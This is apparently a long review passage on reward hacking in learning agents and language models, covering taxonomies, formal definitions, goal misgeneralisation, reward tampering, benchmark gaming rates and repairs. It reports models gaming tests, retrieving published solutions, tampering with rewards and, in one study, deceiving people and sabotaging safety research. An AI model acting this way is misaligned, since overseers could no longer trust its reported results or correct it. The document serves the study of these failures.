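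This last category is hard to apply to learning agents. The teacher who alters scores is a causal case if the teacher uses the measure, but an adversarial one if somebody else uses it to judge the teacher. H59 could likewise be either, depending on whether a heuristic counts as part of Lenat's program or as a separate party. If every learner that responds to a reward is a separate party, nearly all specification gaming is adversarial and the category is not very informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a narrower sense, in which the agent actively manipulates the measure, and says this was not expected of the models tested.

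The bicycle case fits none of the four categories well, because the fault lay in how the rewards added up over time. The reward contained no random error, the agent did not tamper with anything, and a bicycle riding in a circle is not in an extreme state. One can treat the whole ride as a single state with an extreme total reward, but that obscures the lack of a penalty for riding away from the goal.

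### Are simulator bugs a separate problem?

Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs and badly chosen rewards are the same underlying problem, which they call "a failure of abstraction". The designer relies on a simplified picture of the environment, often without stating it, and the agent can exploit the errors in that picture. This is their reply to the objection that an exploit like the simulated walker's slide is irrelevant to the real world, which has no simulator bugs. They expect designers to make more of these mistakes as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

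The table above fits this account, since each row contains a false assumption, whether about rewards, sensors or physics. But so does almost any engineering failure, such as a bridge that collapses in a storm. These cases differ because a learner tries many behaviours and tends to repeat those that earn the most reward, whereas a storm does not search for the wind direction that does the most damage.

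Krakovna and colleagues give special attention to the assumption that the agent cannot affect the specification itself. They regard it as true in a sandboxed simulator but not in the real world, where an agent might reach the computer that holds the reward function. H59 and the deleted answer files show that the assumption can also fail in an ordinary computer experiment.

There is a good case for treating simulator bugs separately, because each is a flaw in one program rather than a feature of the physical world. Engineers can test a simulator against the physical world, but they have no comparable way to test a reward against what a person wants. Repairs also tend to work. During the development of the video game NERO, simulated robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game's software and carried them straight up walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots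 walked around the walls. Lehman and colleagues see a benefit in such exploits, because they expose faults that would otherwise stay hidden.

This is right about the particular exploits, most of which disappear outside the simulator, but physical experiments also rest on false assumptions. Layzell's radio evolved on real hardware, where the false assumption was that any output signal came from the circuit. *AI Finds A Way* argues that in the real world anything that can influence the score, including wiring and stray signals, becomes part of the environment. An exploit in a simulator is therefore fairly good evidence that a search will use whatever false assumption it comes across, but poor evidence about which assumptions will be false elsewhere.

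### Other ways to sort the cases

Before any of these schemes, Amodei and colleagues listed six sources of reward hacking. Four roughly match locations in the table: goals the agent observes only in part, bugs in complicated systems, learned rewards for abstract concepts, and proxies that stop tracking the goal when optimized hard. The fifth, the agent's ability to tamper with the physical device that computes its reward, resembles the case of the deleted answer files. The sixth, feedback loops, has no clear example among the early cases. Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with a program that shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them even more popular.

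Recent classifications mostly concern language models. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) has six categories, including reward tampering, poorly correlated proxies and exploited bugs. Another of the six is "specification gaming", a term the paper also uses for reward hacking as a whole. The category for systematic deviation describes a symptom rather than a cause. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) sorts exploits by the agent's strategy, such as tampering with inputs or adding useless code to satisfy an automatic check, and an exploit can belong to several categories. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* distinguishes between training and use, and a classification with that distinction can also include models that flatter their users after training has ended.

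*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers the most ambitious scheme, attributing reward hacking to three forces. Compression reduces a complicated goal to a simple score, so that very different behaviours earn the same mark, as an empty list and a correctly sorted one did in GenProg's tests. Amplification is the pressure of the search towards such blind spots. These two forces correspond to the gap and the search in the four conditions above. The third, co-adaptation, means that the learner and its evaluator change in response to each other. This adds to the four conditions, because most early scores never changed during training. Wang and colleagues expect co-adaptation to often entrench blind spots instead of removing them. Ibarz and colleagues found the opposite in Atari games, but their judge was usually a program with access to the true score.

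Wang and colleagues also describe four levels of exploitation: surface features such as the length of an answer, shortcuts such as invented reasoning, the evaluator's blind spots, and the tests, logs or cameras through which people observe the system. They describe exploitation as escalating through these levels as capability increases and optimisation gets stronger. The early cases do not follow that order. The program that deleted its answer files in 2010 belongs at the highest level, but its behaviour came from a random change to its code.

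## How can gaming be told apart from other surprising behaviour?

A learner that games its score and a learner that finds a brilliant solution both score well. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the experts and proved pivotal. The simulated arm that flipped a Lego brick to raise its underside also scored well in a surprising way. Krakovna and colleagues put the move and the flip at opposite ends of a spectrum of unexpected solutions, but admit that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

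They attribute the difference to whether the specification was right. The rules of Go define a win, and DeepMind wanted a program that won, so a strange move that helped to win was welcome. In the brick-stacking task, the reward measured the height of the brick's underside, which was only a proxy for stacking the brick. This distinction works for clear cases like these but not for those in between. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* mentions an agent that learned to cartwheel in Half-Cheetah, a standard test with a simulated running robot, and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. The cartwheel might count as a discovery if the goal was speed, but not if the goal was a running gait.

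Designers can sometimes write down their intention before training. Leike and colleagues did this in their gridworlds by using a hidden performance function to define which behaviour counted as failure. In larger tasks, much of the intention becomes clear only when someone sees it violated. The expert who rejected Schoenauer's chaotic rock layouts recognised the fault at once, but nobody had put it into the fitness function. If designers judge only afterwards, however, they may have changed their minds about what they wanted. Bird and Layzell, for example, set out to evolve an oscillator and were pleased to get a radio. Designers can at least write down a few questions beforehand, such as whether the boat finished the race, and judge the rest by inspection.

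### Two policies and four numbers

Skalse and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the intention is already a number, the true reward. They then ask when a proxy reward could lead a learner astray. Writing J for a policy's expected return, they call the two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Gaming is possible when some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the designer rewards only the attic.

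| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |

If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic, its proxy reward rises by 1 and the owner's reward falls by 1, so the rewards are hackable. The robot doesn't have to make that switch, and could also earn the full proxy reward by cleaning all three rooms.

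Leaving something out of the reward is not always dangerous. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. Ignoring differences in value can also be safe. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the designer gives a reward of 1 for each. Any two rooms are worth more than any single room, which matches the proxy's ranking. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, while the owner would prefer the kitchen.

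These safe proxies stop being safe once the robot can act at random. Take the designer who rewards the attic and the bedroom. Cleaning everything is best under both rewards, with a true return of 3 and a proxy return of 2, and cleaning nothing is worst under both. The robot could also toss a weighted coin each morning and clean everything with probability λ, for a true return of 3λ and a proxy return of 2λ. This gives a scale on which to place any other policy. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true return of 1, the same as λ = 1/3, but a proxy return of 0, the same as λ = 0. Any λ between the two produces a conflict:

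| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Clean everything with probability 1/6 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The same construction works whenever some policy falls at different points on the scale under the two rewards. The rewards never conflict if every policy falls at the same point under both, because they then rank all policies identically. The only other exception is a trivial reward, which gives every policy the same return, so no change of policy can raise it. Therefore, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy is safe only if it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

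A robot that tosses a coin in the morning and acts on the result all day has to remember it, so its policy depends on more than the current state. Skalse and colleagues need a harder proof for policies without such memory. That proof uses the fact that a return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, where each weight is how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. Potential-based shaping passes their test because it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

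Restricting the policies helps only if the restriction is severe. With a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight ways of choosing rooms without chance, there is always a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. But *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse's later summary of the work, explains that this is mostly because a reward can be changed slightly without reversing any ranking in a finite list, and such a change is unlikely to be of much practical use. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or that act almost without randomness, does not help, because the theorem applies to any such set that still contains a continuous range of policies, as these do.

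### Is the definition too strict?

Skalse and colleagues think their definition of a hackable reward is arguably too broad, because it counts conflicts that a learner would hardly ever meet. A robot rewarded for clean dishes might in principle solve climate change instead, which would earn it no reward but be worth a great deal to its owner. The robot's reward therefore conflicts with its owner's interests, but few people would call it hacking if the robot just washed the dishes. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Since nearly every reward in the early experiments was hackable in this sense, the definition cannot distinguish the circling boat from an agent that behaved well.

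In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) try to define reward hacking itself. They start from a base policy, which is an ordinary way of acting, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

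One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. Cars trained on the proxy blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The proxy-trained policy's true return was about −57,000, compared with −2,300 for the base policy and −900 for a policy trained on the true reward. In four other environments, the proxies also correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising them also made the true return worse.

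This definition matches common usage better, but whether an agent is hacking now depends on the choice of base policy. The CoastRunners boat was hacking if the base policy is a person who finishes the race, but not if it is an untrained boat that also never finishes, because it did no worse than that. Researchers who trained agents from scratch in the 1990s often had no obvious base policy to choose. The definition also excludes an agent that exploits a small loophole but still does better than the base policy, though Krakovna's catalogue might well include such a case.

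Later work has still built on it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that a repaired reward is not hackable, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a simpler criterion, which is met when the proxy reward greatly exceeds the true reward for some action in some state. This seems too loose. In a task that never ends, a proxy that adds 1,000 to every true reward would meet the criterion everywhere without changing which policy is best.

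### Failures to learn and faults in the code

An engineer deciding how to fix an oddly behaving robot can start by checking its score. When Popov and colleagues rewarded their robot arm only for stacked bricks, it never stacked them and earned nothing, so it had failed to learn. The arm that flipped the brick was rewarded for doing so, which suggests the reward was at fault. Urzelai and colleagues used the same comparison to distinguish bad learning from bad teaching.

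A middling score should also be compared with what the intended behaviour would have earned. If the intended behaviour would have scored higher, the learner has not found the best behaviour available, though the reward may also be flawed. The bicycle agent earned reward by circling, but less than it could have, so its behaviour was partly gaming and partly incomplete learning.

An ordinary software bug shows up without any learner. Laidlaw and colleagues give the extreme case of a reward with its sign reversed. Training on it would make the true reward fall, but they argue that this is not hacking, because the reversed reward was never a reasonable proxy. A designer can find such a bug without training anything, by scoring a few ordinary behaviours by hand and seeing, for example, that a tidy room scores −10 and an untidy one scores 0.

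That check would not have revealed the error in Popov's draft reward, because the error matters only if the brick turns over, which few people would think to try. The case was both a bug and gaming, since the search found a strategy that exploited the bug. The "superweapons" in Krakovna's catalogue apparently involved only a bug.

### A correct reward and the wrong aim

An agent can also learn the wrong thing from a reward that was right throughout training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on simple video games and then changed one feature of each game:

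| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is anywhere | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | The target is a yellow line | There is a red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
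| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different reward. The CoinRun agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward, so the rewards didn't favour either goal. Skinner's rewards also didn't distinguish between jumping up the wall and jumping at a stripe, and his Dalmatian may have learned to jump at the stripe.

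The clearest test is whether the unwanted behaviour appears during training. The CoinRun agent did what its designers wanted until they moved the coin, whereas the circling boat was already doing the wrong thing while it trained. The repairs differ too. Without changing the reward, Langosco and colleagues made the agents much more likely to go for the coin by placing it at random positions in just 2% of the training levels.

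A score in the new setting can look like partial success unless it is compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent reached the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, but the baseline agent reached it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava. Watching the trained agent showed that it ran on past the coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses two tests of one agent to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, so its skills had failed. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent moved about as well as before but followed the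 partner from one penalty to the next, scoring worse than if it had stood still.

Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from gaming by the feedback. In gaming, the feedback is incorrect because it favours something undesirable, whereas in goal misgeneralisation it is correct but incomplete, since several goals fit it equally well. The distinction is less firm than this suggests. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, and by that definition the CoinRun designers also misspecified their task by putting the coin at the end of every level. In the maze with a line, the classification depends on whether the designers meant "yellow thing" or "line", which the training never settled.

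The test also requires a record of the training. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers had trained it to be harmless. If the people who rated its answers during training had preferred harmless ones, this was misgeneralisation. But their instructions put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* makes the general point that nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether a model is exploiting a faulty training reward.

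### Tampering with the reward

Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, such as the sensors, the code or the memory that stores the reward. One way to detect it is to repeat the behaviour with a clean copy of the scoring system that the learner cannot change. The program that deleted the answer files would lose its perfect score, and Eurisko's heuristic H59 would lose its high rating. The vacuum cleaner that drove backwards would score as well as before, because it did not tamper with its bumpers.

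Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They find the boundary imprecise, because a reward function could in principle rule out tampering if the state it takes as input includes its effects. The boundary is hard to draw when, for example, an agent blocks a camera. The camera and the code are intact, so clean copies of them would give the same high score, yet the agent has corrupted what the camera sees.

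The test fails altogether when the standard is a person's preferences. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that its designers reward for satisfying drivers. It could earn a high reward by giving good directions or by nudging drivers to prefer destinations that are easier to reach. Once the drivers' preferences have changed, there is no unaltered copy of them to score the system against.

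An agent can tamper without wanting a high reward, as the accidental deletion of the answer files shows. Researchers disagree about whether training could produce an agent that does want reward.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that trained agents usually will not become reward optimisers, which Turner defines as agents that would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. The essay concerns deep reinforcement learning without planning, in which training adjusts a network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. On this account, reward shapes the agent, but the agent need not represent reward at all.

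Turner describes a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was doing just before, such as spotting rubbish and picking it up. Turner argues that even if the robot later works out that the button has this effect, it still has no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses.

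Turner argues that training for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that their aim.

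Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return, but only under conditions such as trying every action often enough. Turner considers those conditions irrelevant to an agent in the real world, where trying everything would soon destroy it.

In an early reply, Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, argues that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever will bring reward should outperform trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour it. Lukas Finnveden adds that this is more likely when the reward always differs slightly from the intended task. For example, an agent trained on human ratings can nearly always do a little better by working out what the raters will like. Steven Byrnes defends a weaker form of Turner's view. An agent that already cares about the task may avoid situations that would teach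 it to care about reward instead, and other features of training can favour one policy over another that scores slightly better.

The agent that followed its partner from penalty to penalty is some evidence for Turner's view. It could observe its past rewards, but it kept following. However, the agent was simple, and Christiano's argument concerns systems that can work out how people score them. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* reports no known case of a model that seeks reward for its own sake.

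The dispute affects what "exploit" can mean for the early agents. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which an agent acts to bring about, from a success metric, by which its behaviour is judged. For Sims's creatures, speed was only a success metric. The fitness function decided which creatures survived, but no creature received its score, and a tower that fell over was not trying to do well. Saying that the tower exploited the fitness function describes only how its fall produced a high score.

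The bicycle agent is closer to pursuing reward, since Sarsa estimates future reward and generally prefers the action with the highest estimate. But it learned those estimates from past rides, and if training stopped, they would stay the same even if circling no longer earned anything. A few early programs did fully pursue their score. Cook's bicycle controller and Tom Murphy's Nintendo player tried actions in a simulator or game and chose whichever scored best. When Cook changed the scoring rule, the controller's choices changed immediately. After such a change, a trained network like the one that steered the CoastRunners boat would have kept circling until someone retrained it.

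## Do more capable learners game more, and what restrains them?

The CoastRunners boat kept scoring in its lagoon because it had learned to time each lap to the reappearing targets, most of which a clumsier agent would have missed. If many exploits need skill, gaming should get worse as learners improve, because a stronger learner tries more policies and can carry out harder ones. A reward function that worked well for years could then fail after the learner is upgraded.

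But a stronger learner should also find more legitimate solutions. The Minecraft agent that could make real tools had little need for the recipe-book trick that the other agent learned. The argument doesn't show which effect is larger, so researchers have had to measure it.

### Larger networks, lower true rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the first systematic study. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: driving a few cars among human drivers, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, varying the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and then scored them with the true reward.

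| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did the true return fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | |
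| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In the clearest case, the proxy was average speed, which also led cars to block the on-ramps in Laidlaw and colleagues' test. Here only the larger networks blocked the ramps. Smaller ones let the cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Suppose merging slows all 20 cars to 27 metres per second. If one car stays on the ramp and the other 19 travel at 30, the average speed is 28.5, so the proxy is higher when that car and its passengers stay there forever.

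Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways. When they let a car control its acceleration more finely, the proxy return stayed about the same and the true return fell. More testing for infection, which gave the epidemic policy better information, had a similar but weaker effect. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true return and then lowered it. Larger networks had done no harm with such a proxy, so a reward that works when capability increases in one way can fail when it increases in another.

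The sudden drops are the most worrying result because they were hard to predict from the trend among smaller networks. The proxies were also plausible, and most had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even under the policies that did badly.

However, two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the epidemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored badly because Pan and colleagues counted the political damage of acting before the public could see a crisis. In the diabetes task, the larger network reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. At the researchers' prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one emergency pays for about 4,200 units. The larger network's treatment cost more than it saved, though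 many patients would still prefer it. Because the researchers wrote these proxies to be faulty, five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail.

### Why a proxy helps before it harms

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a geometric explanation for the rise and fall in Riverraid in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A reward function defines a direction, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, because a policy cannot be in more than one state at a time.

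A hypothetical walker faces the same problem in two dimensions. The walker wants to get as far east as possible but follows a faulty compass north-east. After going 10 metres east and 10 metres north, the walker reaches a wall that runs 2 metres north for every metre west. The walker turns and follows the wall because this still brings some progress north-east.

| Position | Metres east (true reward) | Metres east plus metres north (proxy) |
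|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| At the wall | 10 | 20 |
| Further along the wall | 6 | 24 |

Where no constraint blocks the optimisation path, following any proxy within 90° of the true reward raises the true return. When the path meets a constraint, it turns away from the proxy's direction, sometimes so far that the true return falls. Each further constraint turns it more, so extra optimisation becomes riskier. If the proxy is close to the true reward, the path can turn further before the true return starts to fall.

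This leads to a stopping rule. If the designer believes that the proxy lies within an angle θ of the true reward, training should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < (length of the proxy reward) × sin θ

With θ = 45° and a proxy of length √2, the walker's threshold is 1. The walker gains about 1.41 per metre crossing the field but about 0.45 following the wall, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops the walker at the wall. It would also stop a second walker with the same compass who wants to go north, even though that walker would have gained 8 metres by following the wall. The rule has to be safe for every true reward within that angle of the proxy, so it often prevents progress that would have been safe.

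Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial tasks, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, with pairs of random rewards blended to different degrees. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, counting even tiny drops, so stronger optimisation of a flawed proxy risks lowering the true return but does not always do so. The stopping rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of task. It also needs a trustworthy value for θ, and visit frequencies that are hard to estimate in large tasks.

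### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Most recent measurements concern language models. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many of these models to write out their reasoning before they answer, often rewarding maths and coding solutions that a program can check.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compares four openly available models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. Across eight settings, such as one where a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale, the further-trained version gamed 32% to 170% more often. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% elsewhere. Part of the difference comes from ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to game them. Letting models reason for longer raised the rates slightly on average, but it lowered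 every model's rate in at least one setting.

How often a model games its task can depend more on the task than on the model. In 2025 the independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI's o3 gamed 30.4% of its attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. The same year, Bondarenko and colleagues reported that reasoning models gamed a chess test. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* adapted that test and three other scenarios. Overall, o3 gamed by far the most, often even when told not to. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gamed less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

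The most useful comparison across generations comes from the company Scale AI. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 attempts that had passed five benchmarks. They counted an attempt as gaming only if the record showed the model deliberately getting credit by improper means. On SWE-Bench Pro, which asks models to solve problems from real software projects, this usually meant finding the published solution:

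| Company | Model | Tasks compared | Tasks gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rise fits the argument that stronger learners find more exploits. Fable 5 gamed 25 tasks that Opus 4.7 had passed without gaming, while Opus 4.7 gamed only one that Fable 5 passed without gaming. The later fall does not fit the argument, since no one thinks Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were too weak to find a published solution. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because they did not give every model the same access to the internet and to project histories. A model that stops gaming a task may also fail it, which removes the task from the comparison. This explains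 only a little of the fall between Anthropic's models, because Fable 5 had gamed 67% of the 36 tasks that both it and Fable 5.1 passed.

Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had gamed 12 of its passes on those tasks, so some of its apparent skill was gaming. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 post from the coding company Cursor, Jain similarly found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on SWE-Bench Pro came from retrieving a solution. The model's score dropped sharply when Cursor restricted access to the internet and the project's history.

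Other benchmarks give very different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the highest in its suite. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, reports 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 and 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The tests differ too much for these figures to show that Anthropic's models became far worse between versions 4.5 and 4.6. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which uses 21 games with planted loopholes, found that a model's rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another.

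In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models game more often. Two of the studies it covers found that they generally do, though each found an exception in one company's models. A third found the opposite. Rogero is more confident that the exploits have become more sophisticated. Capability seems to determine which exploits a model can use, while training and the test environment strongly affect how often it uses them.

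Low rates on a few benchmarks have not reassured everyone. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Two days after that report, Christiano said in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that fixing exploits and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. Christiano has long experience of the problem, but the benchmark results neither establish nor refute this forecast.

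### What language models add to the problem

When a language model passes a coding test by copying the answer, the fault is in the test, which checks only the final program. GenProg's tests had a similar flaw, since they checked only whether the output was sorted. In both cases, as with the bicycle that rode in circles, the score left out part of what the designers intended.

The bicycle agent, however, had no information about what Randløv and Alstrøm wanted apart from its reward. A language model can often describe the user's wishes accurately and still act against them. Rogero cites models that referred to an instruction in their written reasoning while breaking it. The review also reprints METR's 2025 results for one task with different instructions:

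| Instruction added | Attempts gamed |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |

The round figures suggest small samples, so the differences may mean little. Still, none of the instructions came close to solving the problem. In *BAITBENCH*, a similar warning lowered the rate by about 6 percentage points from a base above 50%. Specific prohibitions can work better, although a designer who can name the exploit in advance could usually fix the task instead. When *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* told models exactly which exploit to avoid, gaming fell almost to zero on the sales task, but it fell less on coding tasks.

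In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of gamed attempts came with an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Written reasoning therefore doesn't prove that the agent knew it was cheating.

Learning to game its rewards can also change how a language model behaves in other situations, whereas the bicycle agent could only ride a bicycle. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. As the model learned to game its tests, it also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from complex tasks.

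Strict instructions against gaming made the side effects worse. Telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable helped more. One explanation is that training then rewards the model for doing something permitted rather than for disobeying. Rogero notes that researchers understand the effect poorly and that it has gaps. This approach also leaves the gaming in place, so it limits the side effects without fixing the task.

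*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes a large model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 environments with known loopholes. In simulations, the model tampered with its reward and carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, but it behaved well in tests without a clear grader. The researchers conclude that it appears to seek reward within each task. This supports Christiano's side of the dispute over whether training can produce an agent that pursues reward, though only for a model trained to game on an unusual scale.

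### Repairing the task

The oldest restraint is to remove the loophole, as Sims and Vamplew did. With more capable learners, a repair has to block every route to the same exploit. Luo and colleagues repaired three benchmark tasks and then ran models on them again. In one task, their first repair blocked the recorded route to a hidden test but left a second copy of the test elsewhere. The repair looked complete because replaying the old exploit failed, but a model found the copy in one of seven new attempts.

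Another task asked for a description of an industrial robot, and three models had downloaded an existing one. After the researchers cut off the internet, each model made three new attempts. Only one attempt by Fable 5 succeeded, and it did so honestly. Three repaired tasks are too few to show how well such repairs work in general, but they are a reason to test repairs with new attempts as well as the old exploit.

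### Inferring the intended reward

Repairs deal with exploits that someone has already seen. To prepare for unseen ones, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a definition of it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the central assumption that designers tend to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment.

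Suppose the designer trains the toy-tidying robot in a bedroom without a vase, using a reward that doesn't mention vases. If the robot takes the reward literally, it values a broken vase at zero and will drive through one in a new house to save time. Under inverse reward design, the robot instead treats the reward as no evidence about vases, because with no vase in the bedroom, the designer would have written the same reward whether a broken vase was worth −10, 0 or 10.

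If the three values are equally likely, their average is zero, so a robot that maximises the average will take a shortcut worth 1 point despite its uncertainty. A robot that plans for the worst case will go round the vase. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes the method's benefit to this caution in unfamiliar situations, and reports that reward hacking decreased in the original experiments. The agent can also ask the designer about the situations it is least sure of.

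Inverse reward design assumes that the reward works well in the training environment, so it suits rewards that fail only in a new environment. It would not have prevented most of the early cases, which went wrong during training. Randløv and Alstrøm's first reward, for example, produced circling in the training environment itself, and an agent that assumed the reward worked well there would have inferred that they wanted something like circling.

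### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who has a policy that behaves acceptably can penalise the learner for departing from it. The learner then maximises

J_proxy(π) − β × D(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the trusted policy, D measures how differently the two policies act, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If hacking means doing worse than a base policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, a strong enough penalty must prevent it, because the learner can hardly depart from the base policy at all.

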